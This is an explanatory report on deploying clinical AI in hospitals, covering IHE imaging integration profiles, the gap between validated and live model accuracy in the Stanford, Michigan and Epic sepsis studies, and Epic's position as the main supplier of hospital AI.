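Labels can also cause problems when they are entered correctly, because manufacturers describe the same kind of CT series in different words. The review *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* notes that this makes it difficult to identify series reliably. A rule written for one manufacturer's wording may not match any series from a scanner the hospital later buys from another manufacturer.

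Even a complete and accurate header may lack information the software needs. IHE asks whether software should look for a pneumothorax on a chest X-ray without knowing if the patient has symptoms. The symptoms may be recorded in the order or the EHR, but they are not in the image. IHE's workflow therefore lets a request for analysis include the reason for the examination, the admitting diagnosis, the patient's age, the body region and any earlier scans.

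Earlier scans matter because radiologists often judge an abnormality by whether it has changed. A tool that measures the growth of a lung nodule needs the previous scan, which may be in another hospital's PACS or under a different patient number. If the search doesn't find it, a tool that requires a comparison will not run, while one that runs without it may present a nodule that has been stable for five years as new. The Royal Surrey's tool cannot compare scans, so it avoids both problems, but a radiographer who uses it told Phillips that they hoped a future version would make comparisons.

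Kämmerer (2025), in *AIGI*, reports on a 2024 test in Trieste in which nine organisations spent four days connecting eight systems, including PACS, RIS and AI tools. The needs they identified included access to earlier scans and a standard way to specify to a router which images a tool requires. Until products support such a standard, someone at each hospital has to write the routing rules by hand from the supplier's documentation. A simple safeguard is to compare the number of chest X-rays in the RIS each day with the number of results the AI tool returned. A sudden gap would reveal a faulty rule, although a few mislabelled scans would go unnoticed.

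### The IHE profiles and who supports them

DICOM and HL7 leave many choices open, and an IHE "profile" settles some of them by assigning each system a role and specifying the messages it must send or accept. Suppliers test their products against one another's at events called Connectathons.

The workflow profile, AIW-I, covers requests for analysis. One system creates a task that specifies the type of analysis, the images and a priority. A task manager assigns the task to a suitable tool, which fetches the images, runs the model and records where it stored the result. The manager can push tasks to the tools, or the tools can pull tasks from it, which is useful if the manager has no data on how busy each tool is. Other systems can subscribe to progress updates, so a hospital could use the profile to count completed analyses.

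The results profile, AIR, builds every result from a small set of elements, such as findings, measurements, locations and segmented regions. An AI tool has to produce only the elements it needs, but an archive must store all of them and a viewer must display all of them, so a viewer needs no new software for each new tool. In June 2025, IHE added a trial profile, *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)*, for recording radiologists' assessments of the results.

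PACS vendors have so far adopted AIR mainly for storage. Sectra's *IHE Integration Statement* (2024) lists the archive role but not the display role, and so does its *IHE integration statement* (2025), which covers the October 2025 version of its PACS. AGFA HealthCare's *Enterprise Imaging 8.4.x IHE Integration Statement* (2025) shows that the company added the archive role in June 2025 but had not added the display role by October. AGFA prefers the older DICOM transfer method, and customers who want to send results over the newer web-based one must involve AGFA's services staff. Neither vendor lists AIW-I.

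These documents record formal commitments, but a viewer may be able to show some structured results that its vendor hasn't committed to supporting. Visage Imaging's *AI Results*, for example, describes a viewer that uses a field from AIR to label a result as a diagnostic aid, with the algorithm's name and version. Two vendors are also a small sample, but the low-dose CT review likewise found uneven support for structured reports and segmentations among PACS viewers. Some systems still depend on pictures or proprietary overlays.

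The AIR and AIW-I profiles were both still in trial status in February 2026, according to notes from IHE's radiology committee. The committee kept AIW-I there with the comment "Need more experience". Thirteen vendors had tested AIR since 2022, but it might still need changes that would break existing products. Nobody had tested its "result trees", which group related results so that a radiologist sees a few headline findings first. In IHE's example, a chest CT yields 43 items that a viewer could reduce to two.

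Many AI developers are new to medicine and do not support radiology's standards, according to Kent Hutson, who co-chairs IHE's radiology planning committee. In RSNA's *Integrating Imaging Tools Helps Radiology AI Deliver Real Value*, Hutson urges hospitals to require support for IHE profiles when they invite bids. The vendors' statements suggest that hospitals should also specify the role each product must play. A hospital that asks only for "AIR support" could end up with an archive that stores structured results and a viewer that cannot show them. Vendors are also trying other ways to connect AI tools. In March 2026, Sectra (2026) announced prototypes based on the Model Context Protocol, a general standard for connecting AI to other software.

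### Direct connections or a shared platform

A hospital can connect each tool directly to its PACS, or connect the PACS once to a platform that routes images to many tools and collects their results. Some platforms are also marketplaces, with a catalogue of tools from different developers. Philips' *AI Manager*, which Vestre Viken uses, offers more than 100 applications through one connection.

A hospital group with five tools and four PACS needs 5 × 4 = 20 connections if every tool connects directly to every PACS. With a platform in the middle, each tool and each PACS connects once, so the group needs 5 + 4 = 9. A sixth tool would add four connections to the direct design and one to the platform design. If the original five tools must also set priorities in four separate RIS, the totals rise to 40 connections for the direct design and 13 for the platform design.

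A platform does not reduce the number of connections for a hospital with a single PACS, since five tools would need five direct connections or six with a platform. It may still save the hospital work if the supplier has already connected the tools, because the hospital then only has to connect the platform to its PACS.

Testing does not shrink in the same way, because each of the five tools still has to work with the scanners and labels at each of the four sites, which makes 20 combinations to check. Hospitals that share a platform must also agree on settings. Phillips reports that English trusts sharing an imaging network already have to do this, and the Royal Surrey's digital manager complains of "reinventing the wheel" with each new product.

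Every tool also comes to depend on the platform. If it fails, all four sites lose all five tools, whereas the failure of a direct connection affects only one tool at one site. The platform's owner decides which tools to offer and may also sell the PACS or RIS, as Philips does. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* warns that vendors' product families can restrict access to images and structured data. The owner may also control the form of the results, because AIR allows a platform to encode them for a tool. If the platform can produce only pictures, the radiologist will receive a tool's detailed segmentations as a picture.

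A hospital that leaves a platform must replace all nine connections and rewrite the selection rules, and it may not get to choose when. Bayer withdrew its support for the Blackford platform in 2025, according to the software company RT Medical. Wide adoption of AIW-I would make platforms easier to swap. A hospital can also build its own platform, as the University of Pennsylvania did, but it will then need engineers to maintain it for as long as any of the tools are in use.

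## Why a validated model can perform worse in a live hospital

Before a hospital installs a model, researchers usually validate it by testing it on past patients whose records they did not use for training. A model that does well on this test may be less accurate on live data. When Corbin and colleagues ran their 12 laboratory models silently at Stanford in January and February 2023, every model had a lower AUROC than in its earlier test on past orders.

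| Result the model predicts | AUROC, past orders (2021) | AUROC, live orders (2023) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| White blood cells | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Carbon dioxide | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Potassium | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Haemoglobin | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Blood urea nitrogen | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Magnesium | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Haematocrit | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
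| Albumin | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Creatinine | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Platelets | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| Calcium | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

The average drop was just under 0.05. For sodium, the chance that the model would rank an abnormal result below a normal one rose from 21% to 29%.

Each past test used only about 2,000 orders, so the figures are uncertain. For six of the models, including those for sodium and haemoglobin, the uncertainty ranges for past and live accuracy do not overlap. For others, such as calcium, the drop could be due to chance. Seven of the models also predict parts of the same blood panel, so the 12 drops are not independent. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all 12.

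### Five possible causes

Warehouse data is tidier than live data because staff have had time to finish it. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021), Ötles, Oh and colleagues found that the flag marking a laboratory result as abnormal at University of Michigan Health can appear up to a day after the result. Staff there also revise the start and end dates of medications as treatment plans change. A model tested on the finished record may therefore use information that nobody had at the time of the prediction.

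Sometimes the data is available but the mapping is wrong. Michigan's EHR sent the same patient locations to the warehouse and the live database, but the two processed them differently, so the same bed could have a different code in each.

Accuracy can also change when the event that triggers the model selects different patients. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a model at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. Its AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Very few of those patients had sepsis, and the model could easily give most of them low scores. A developer who tests the model on all encounters will therefore get different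 results from a hospital that runs it only for admitted patients.

Patients, treatments and working practices also change over time. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Michigan opened new units and saw fewer patients in its existing ones, which affected a model that used patients' locations as inputs.

The last cause is that some inputs reflect what clinicians already suspect. This is harder to detect because it can inflate accuracy on live data as well as on past data. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 14:00 and orders antibiotics. The model counts antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, so its score crosses the alert threshold at 14:15. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 17:00. A test that uses 17:00 as the time of onset will count the alert as almost three hours early, although it came 15 minutes after the doctor had acted.

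### What the Stanford trial can explain

The Stanford team did not retrain the models during the trial, and the trial was silent, so neither an altered model nor clinicians' reactions can explain the drop. But several other things changed at once. The orders came from 2023 instead of 2021, the data came from the live record instead of the warehouse, and the models scored orders as clinicians signed them instead of a random sample of past ones. Corbin and colleagues suggest drift, imperfect mapping and data that was not yet available as possible causes, but their design cannot show how much each contributed.

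The patients in the live trial seem to have differed from those in the warehouse sample. The average age of patients with a magnesium order was 53 in the warehouse sample and 62 in the live trial, and the share of sodium results that were abnormal rose from 12% to 17%. The hospital's patients may have changed over time, since the warehouse sample covers 2015 to 2021, or the trigger may have picked out a different group.

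To narrow this down, the team could wait for the orders from early 2023 to reach the warehouse, then run the same models on that version of the data. If the sodium model's AUROC returned to 0.79, the problem would be in the live data. If it stayed at 0.71, the cause would more likely be a change in patients or practice.

### Separating time from data systems at Michigan

Ötles and colleagues made this comparison with a model that predicts which inpatients will develop *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that can spread in hospitals. They trained it on admissions from 2013 to 2017 and ran it silently each day from July 2020 to June 2021, covering 26,864 hospital stays. They later extracted the data for the same stays from the warehouse and scored them again. They had also tested the model on the previous year's patients, so they had three sets of results.

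| Patients | Data source | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Warehouse | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21 | Warehouse | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21 | Live | 0.767 | 0.189 |

AUROC fell by 0.011 overall, from 0.778 to 0.767. The change of year raised it by 0.005, to 0.783, and the change of data source lowered it by 0.016, to 0.767. The team concluded that differences in data systems harmed the model's ranking of patients more than the passage of time did.

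The Brier score gives the opposite result. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for infection, 0 for no infection), so a lower score is better. The change of year made it worse by 0.023 and the change of data source by only 0.003. In both years, the model's risk scores were far too high to use as probabilities, though staff could have used them to rank patients. Only 0.7% of the patients in the live trial developed the infection, and giving everyone a risk of 0.7% would have produced a Brier score of about 0.007.

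The evidence for splitting the drop in AUROC into two steps is weak. The live trial included only 188 infections, and the uncertainty range for the total drop runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so there may have been no drop. The two steps also overlap, because the "change of year" includes a change in how the team selected patients. The team identified inpatients for 2019–20 from codes that staff can revise later, and for 2020–21 from the hospital's live list of patients.

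The comparison still helped the team find faults. Using data from the first half of the trial, they replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the warehouse version. Replacing the medication history produced the largest gain, raising the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787. The software had to combine warehouse and live tables to include the most recent prescriptions in that history. The team later replaced medication orders, which doctors often cancel, with records of the doses patients received, which arrive later but are more stable.

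Ordinary breakdowns also mattered. The live system failed to run on 10 of 356 days, partly because of a problem with the admissions data feed. The live and warehouse scores were extremely different in 46 stays, 41 of which included many days without a live score.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Wong, Ötles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes. The team set the alert threshold at 6, within the range Epic recommended.

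The model's AUROC was 0.63. It caught 843 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709. It flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total. Of those, 12.1% involved sepsis (the positive predictive value), so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Clinicians had already recognised many of these cases. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the patients the model missed still received antibiotics on time. The model caught 183 patients who had not received them on time. An alert could have helped these patients most, and they made up about one in 38 of those flagged.

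Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital would before using it. It said the threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", and that doctors and nurses should have a higher one. It added that the model would likely have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

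The last point is fair, though finding those patients would have taken a lot of work. The argument about the threshold is weaker. A higher threshold would not have caught any of the 1,709 missed cases or changed the AUROC of 0.63, which does not depend on the threshold.

Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objects to its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis to when clinicians intervened, so the model was partly predicting their decision to intervene.

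Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the original model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients. A large academic hospital like Michigan's is therefore a demanding place to test it.

### Predictions made before clinicians suspect sepsis

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of how timing affected the original model's accuracy. Researchers used scores the model had already produced for 77,000 hospitalised adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. With scores from the whole stay, the AUROC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

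The researchers suspected that the model was relying on tests and treatments that clinicians had ordered because they were already concerned. This is plausible, since the original model used antibiotics as an input. But patients are also less visibly ill earlier in their stay, which would make prediction harder for any model. The study does not show how much each factor contributed to the fall in performance.

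The distinction makes little difference to a hospital deciding whether to buy the model. A hospital that wants an early warning should judge the model by its scores from before clinicians act, because an AUROC for the whole stay includes predictions that arrive too late to help.

### The revised model

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a more complex method based on decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that by August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

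That study compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Version 2 had a higher AUROC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when sepsis is suspected), version 2's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Among the sepsis patients it flagged, the median warning before clinicians recognised the condition ranged from 1.4 hours at one site to 7.1 hours at another.

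A silent trial of 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in 2024 produced mostly similar results. Using the definition of sepsis on which they had trained the model, Dutta and colleagues found no fall in AUROC when they excluded scores generated after the first order for a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics. However, AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded scores generated after the first lactate order. The model may therefore still depend partly on what clinicians have begun to suspect, although excluding these scores may also have changed the mix of patients.

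In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model in silent mode at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston. They used Epic's general model without training it on local data.

| Evaluation of version 2 | Trained on local patients | AUROC per hospital stay | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
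|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, Mass General Brigham | Yes | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, Tufts Medicine | No | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

Version 2 is clearly better than version 1 at ranking patients, but most of its alerts are still false. A hospital would also be unwise to copy another's threshold, because to catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. Epic also advises against using the model's scores in the first hour of a stay if there is no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria in that period, and the study left them out of its accuracy figures.

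These results all come from counting each hospital stay once. Clinicians receive alerts one at a time, and Tuttle and colleagues showed that this can make a large difference. Their per-stay analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest score of the whole stay. They then repeated the test hour by hour, checking whether the patient developed sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and false alerts rose from 6 to 24 for each correct one.

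Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to spare their staff. When the Tufts team simulated silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC dropped to 0.53. An early false alarm could suppress the alert that would have come just before sepsis began.

The other two teams found better results for individual predictions. Mass General Brigham's AUROC was 0.84 over eight hours, and the four health systems had 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours. The lack of local training may explain part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, which excludes any accuracy the model gains by predicting higher risk early in a stay, when sepsis is more common. But false alerts were a heavy burden in every study. Even in the four-system study, staff would have had to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within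 12 hours.

None of these studies can show how well the model finds sepsis patients that clinicians miss entirely. Their main definition of sepsis requires orders for both a culture and antibiotics, so a patient nobody treated would not count as a case.

### How a silent trial works and what it cannot test

A hospital can discover most of these problems before go-live with a silent trial like Stanford's. The team leaves the model and its settings unchanged, then compares its accuracy on live data with its earlier accuracy on data from the warehouse. Corbin and colleagues recommend that hospitals base their final decision on the silent trial's results.

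How the team defines the outcome can change the result considerably. At Mass General Brigham, the same scores gave an AUROC of 0.89 with a definition of sepsis common in research, 0.94 with one based on US quality-reporting rules and 0.85 with one designed for public-health surveillance. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition.

A silent trial also needs enough cases. Five weeks was long enough at Stanford because clinicians order blood tests constantly and the results come back quickly. Michigan's infection model covered an entire large hospital but had only about 16 cases a month, so a five-week trial would have shown very little. A short trial may also miss seasonal changes, and accuracy can drift after the model goes live, so hospitals need to keep monitoring it.

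Some hospitals cannot easily run a silent trial, in which a model runs without staff seeing its output. The four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues already relied on the original sepsis model for patient care, so they could not hide both versions from staff. They switched their alerts to version 2 and kept version 1 running silently for comparison.

The main limitation of a silent trial is still that nobody acts on the predictions, so it cannot show whether alerts will help patients or how they will alter the data. If an alert leads to early treatment that prevents sepsis, a correct prediction will look like a false alarm. If an alert leads doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics, more patients may meet a definition of sepsis that counts those orders, and the model will look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues faced this problem because clinicians at their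 sites could see version 2's alerts. They found that sepsis rates stayed close to earlier levels, which is reassuring but does not rule out a smaller effect.

### How many US hospitals test models on local data

In *Health Affairs*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals. Among hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias, meaning differences in performance between groups of patients.

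Local testing has since become more thorough. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government brief, reports that the share of hospitals that had tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. The share that had tested all or most of them for bias rose from 44% to 57%. If hospitals that had tested only some or a few of their models are included, the 2024 figures are 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. Another 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital's models had been tested for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether they had been tested for bias.

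In 2024, 41% of independent hospitals had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system. The figure for independent hospitals had been 44% the year before, so they did not share in the improvement.

The survey probably overstates how many hospitals know a model's live accuracy. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024, although Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to allow for this. Hospitals reported whether they had evaluated their models using data from "your hospital or health system". A hospital could truthfully answer yes after testing a model on old data from its data warehouse, or at another hospital in its group. The survey had no questions about silent trials, or about whether hospitals had checked predictions from before clinicians acted.

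## The EHR vendor as the main supplier of hospital AI

US hospitals that use predictive models get them mainly from their EHR vendor. Chang and colleagues give the fullest figures in a federal brief. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive models that display their output in the EHR or in an app opened from it, up from 66% in 2023. Of these hospitals, 80% had some models from their EHR vendor, 52% had some from a third party and 50% had built some themselves. Hospitals could name several sources, so the figures add up to more than 100%.

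Adoption was 90% among hospitals with the market-leading EHR and 50% among the rest. It was 86% among hospitals that belonged to a larger system and 37% among independent ones. Chang and colleagues do not name the leading vendor, but by market share it must be Epic.

Part of the gap between vendors comes from differences between their customers. In the 2023 and 2024 surveys combined, Huang and colleagues found a gap in model adoption of 35 percentage points between hospitals with a leading vendor's EHR and the others. Adjusting for factors such as size, ownership, location and system membership reduced it to 20.6 points. Belonging to a system made a bigger difference, 26.8 points. Even the adjusted gap does not prove that the vendor's software leads hospitals to adopt models, since hospitals keen on models may choose their EHR partly for that reason.

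### What the survey counts

The American Hospital Association invites the chief executive of every US hospital to take part in its survey, and the head of IT usually fills it in. The 2024 round ran from April to September, a year before Epic announced its own note-taking tool. The question about models covers older statistical scores as well as machine learning. Hospitals did not report how many models they had from each source or how often staff used them, so a hospital with one rarely used readmission score from its EHR vendor counts the same as a hospital with fifty in heavy use.

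Huang and colleagues reported that 1.0% of respondents in 2023 and 16.8% in 2024 did not know where their models came from, so small changes in the sourcing figures are hard to interpret.

Epic's customers also seem to be over-represented in the 2024 adoption figures. About 58% of the hospitals in those figures used the leading EHR, but KLAS, a health-software research firm, finds Epic in 42% of US acute-care hospitals, according to *Epic install a 'once-in-a-generation opportunity'* in Becker's Hospital Review. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers by characteristics such as size and region, but not by vendor. If 42% of hospitals used the leading EHR, and adoption stayed at 90% among them and 50% among the rest, the national figure would be about 67% instead of 71%. This correction is rough because the two counts may define hospitals differently.

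### Epic's market share and the cost of leaving

The 42% of hospitals that use Epic hold nearly 55% of beds because they are larger than average. Epic's share is still rising. In one year, ten health systems moved 108 hospitals to Epic. Fierce Healthcare's *The AI boom could boost Epic's position, health system execs say* gives a more recent share of 43.7%.

Changing record systems is expensive. Trinity Health, a group of 92 hospitals, has spent years on an $800 million move to a single Epic system, according to *Trinity Health to be largest single instance of Epic by 2026* in Becker's Hospital Review. That is nearly $9 million per hospital, although the total also covers other sites. Few boards would repeat such a project just to get a better sepsis model or note-taking tool from another EHR. When a hospital considers a new AI tool, its current EHR vendor will therefore probably be a candidate.

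### Why the EHR vendor starts ahead

An outside developer has to negotiate a contract and pass a security review before its tool can access patient data. The EHR vendor did most of this years ago. The vendor's tools also work with the record's own data, so the hospital avoids much of the mapping between systems that caused trouble at Stanford and Michigan. The vendor also controls the record's screens, so Stanford needed an interface from Epic to show its own scores in the list of inpatients.

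Bundled pricing can add to these advantages. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, writes in *Damn it, they're good* that Epic now sells some of its AI tools as a bundle at a single price. If a hospital buys a bundle because it wants three of the tools, a fourth tool in it costs nothing extra. An outside company's rival to that fourth tool may be better, but not by enough to justify its full price.

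Epic also benefits from announcing tools early. Wachter reports that the company typically presents them at its summer meeting 6 to 12 months before release, and that many customers then put off buying anything similar.

Executives' explanations fit this account. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the venture firm Redesign Health surveyed 112 senior leaders at US health systems that use Epic. In its report, *The Epic Effect* (2026), 71% described their organisation as "Epic-first", meaning it uses Epic's products whenever possible. The other 29% compared Epic and outside suppliers on equal terms, and none preferred outside suppliers by default. As reasons for choosing Epic, 50% cited the difficulty of deploying an outside product, 48% said Epic's was good enough and 47% cited cost. Nearly half said an outside product would need to show a "significantly higher" return than Epic's.

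For-profit hospital groups supplied 52% of the survey's respondents, while for-profit hospitals made up only about 11% of the hospitals in the federal adoption figures. Redesign Health also invests in startups, so it has an interest in how this market looks to founders and investors.

### AI Charting and an outside note-taking tool

Note-taking tools are a useful test of these advantages because outside companies offered them before Epic did. Epic initially chose not to build one and instead partnered with Abridge, a startup in which it also invested, and with Nuance, which Microsoft owns. It announced its own product in August 2025 and released AI Charting in February 2026. The tool listens to a consultation, drafts the note and prepares orders for the clinician to review. Clinicians can change the note's layout by voice, for example by asking for the history as a bulleted list.

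Epic's announcement gave neither a price nor a list of activation steps, so the comparison below combines what is known about the product with the general requirements for connecting a tool to the record.

| Task | Switching on AI Charting | Adding an outside tool |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Add a product from an existing supplier | Vet a new supplier and negotiate terms |
| Security and privacy | Review a new use of a known system | Review a new company, its cloud service and its access to the record |
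| Patient data | Already in the same software | Set up and test an interface |
| Notes and orders | Appear in the EHR | Set up write-back, or have staff copy the text |
| Login | Use the EHR's own | May need a separate one |
| Accuracy checks and training | Required | Required |
| EHR upgrades | Epic maintains the link | The hospital and supplier recheck the link |

A hospital that uses AI built into its EHR saves effort mainly on connecting the two. It still has to check whether the notes are accurate and teach staff to correct them. Training is easy to neglect, and Pennic (2026), in *KLAS Arch Collaborative 2026 Report*, reports that 75% of clinicians lacked guidance on Epic's AI tools. A built-in product can also rely on outside companies. An Epic spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare (*Epic's AI scribe goes live*) that AI Charting uses a variety of models through Microsoft's cloud, so a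 privacy review has to cover that service too.

The table describes an outside tool with no existing EHR integration, and an established one may need much less work. Pennic (2026), in *The "Platform" Squeeze*, contrasts Epic's AI Charting with outside tools that need separate logins or "data bridges", but Abridge and Nuance had already integrated their tools with Epic. Wright, Nall and colleagues (2026), in *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*, studied the launch of an EHR-integrated tool across a whole academic health system at once. Their paper appeared in the month Epic released AI Charting, so the tool was almost certainly an outside one.

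Mount Nittany Health was leaning towards Epic's AI scribe before Epic had revealed the price. Dr Hunt, one of Mount Nittany's leaders, said in *Health systems explore Epic's AI scribe* (Becker's Hospital Review) that only the price could change the decision. Hunt had seen demonstrations and judged the tool comparable with those already integrated with Epic, but expected it to connect with more of the EHR in future. Mount Nittany's existing Microsoft tool costs "a couple hundred dollars per month per provider". At $200, a hospital with 500 users would pay $1.2 million a year, so even a modest discount could outweigh a small difference in quality.

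Seven organisations had AI Charting at launch, according to TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live*, and Epic reported that early users spent about 26% less time on notes after hours. That figure comes from the seller and from customers who volunteered to go first. Epic has since extended the tool beyond outpatient clinics, and by July 2026 Mount Sinai Medical Center in Florida had introduced it for inpatient nurses (Pennic, 2026, *Mount Sinai Medical Center Extends Epic's Ambient AI to Inpatient Nursing*).

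### Fewer suppliers, and features left switched off

Some hospitals are reducing the number of outside companies they use. HFMA's *Why hospitals and health systems are trimming vendors from their AI roster* (2026) attributes this to disappointing returns and to Epic's growing range of products. Kevin Coloton, who runs a company that manages hospital billing, says customers may reconsider an outside product if Epic merely plans to offer something similar soon. The article's sources are company executives and a McKinsey consultant, and it names no hospital that has dropped a supplier. It is decent evidence of what suppliers hear in sales meetings, but it does not show how many contracts have ended.

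Hospitals can buy Epic's AI tools without using them all at once. Penn State Health, a six-hospital group that is leaving Oracle Health, has contracted for Epic's full AI package. Becker's Hospital Review's *Why Penn State Health is adopting Epic's entire AI suite* reports that the group is choosing which tools to have ready when its new record system goes live and which to leave until later. Memorial Health is holding off on 50 of Epic's AI features, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features* (2026).

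Some hospitals feel pressure to adopt new features faster. At Epic's August 2026 meeting, Tom Bentley, the technology chief at Ohio State University's medical centre, called the pace of new releases "blistering". In Becker's Hospital Review's *A 'blistering' pace*, he wondered whether hospitals were analysing and customising features too much. That probably depends on the feature. A tool that reformats a note needs less scrutiny than one that recommends treatment, but a hospital that receives both from the same supplier could easily approve both quickly.

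### The case for relying on one vendor

Small hospitals have the most to gain from AI supplied with the EHR. CGH Medical Center in Illinois has 99 beds, and *Small Illinois facility rolls out Epic and pursues AI benefits*, in Health Data Management, describes it as one of the smallest organisations to install Epic. Its new EHR came with AI tools that summarise notes and suggest follow-up, according to *Illinois hospital goes live with Epic* in Becker's Hospital Review. A hospital of that size is unlikely to have a team like Stanford's to build such tools or connect a dozen separate products.

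According to federal figures, 82% of independent hospitals with predictive models had some from their EHR vendor, 40% had some from a third party and 23% had built some themselves. Among critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, 90% had models from their EHR vendor, 36% had models from a third party and 44% had built their own. Many of these hospitals might have no predictive models if their EHR vendor didn't supply them.

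A single supplier should also be easier to supervise, because the hospital has one company to contact when something fails and one set of release notes to follow. In TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*, Phil Lindemann, a vice president at Epic, says the company expects to spend more development time on auditing and evaluating AI than on building it. Few startups could afford that. Startups may also fail, whereas a hospital can be confident that Epic will still exist in five years.

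### The case against

Wachter's main objection is that hospitals will settle for tools that are good enough. An administrator at a large health system told Wachter that the system would choose an Epic tool it graded B over an outside tool it graded A-minus. If many buyers do the same, investors will have less reason to fund better tools. Wachter also cites a review in which none of Epic's decision-support models had an AUROC above 0.79. The revised sepsis model has since scored higher. There is little comparable data on startups' products, so their superiority is an assumption. Wachter discloses advising three companies that may compete with Epic.

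When many hospitals share a supplier, its mistakes also reach many of them. Hundreds of hospitals had installed the original Epic Sepsis Model by the time outside researchers showed that it performed poorly at Michigan. A third-party product with the same fault would probably have reached fewer hospitals before anyone noticed.

Epic's customers appear to test their models more than other hospitals do. In the federal survey, 80% of hospitals with the leading EHR had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 52% of those with other EHRs. For bias, the figures were 64% and 45%. Epic's customers may have more staff for this work, but dependence on a vendor has not stopped them from testing.

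The argument about bargaining power is stronger. A hospital that cannot realistically leave its EHR has little leverage over the vendor, and Becker's Hospital Review (2025) reports that Epic does not negotiate prices. An outside tool gives the hospital some leverage because the hospital could keep using it. Once the hospital has cancelled that contract and retrained its staff, it will find a later price rise from the EHR vendor much harder to refuse. In December 2025 the Texas attorney general sued Epic, accusing it of monopolising the EHR market. *14 Epic updates in 30 days*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic called the suit "flawed and misguided".

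### Lock-in or convenience

Hospitals are clearly locked in to their EHRs, in the sense that they would prefer another product but cannot afford to switch. The adoption figures fit poorly with the idea that hospitals are locked in to AI tools in the same way, though they are often read as showing this.

| Hospitals in 2024 | Leading EHR vendor | Other EHR vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Used predictive models | 90% | 50% |
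| Of those, had models from the EHR vendor | 90% | 59% |
| Of those, had third-party models | 51% | 54% |
| Of those, had their own models | 56% | 38% |

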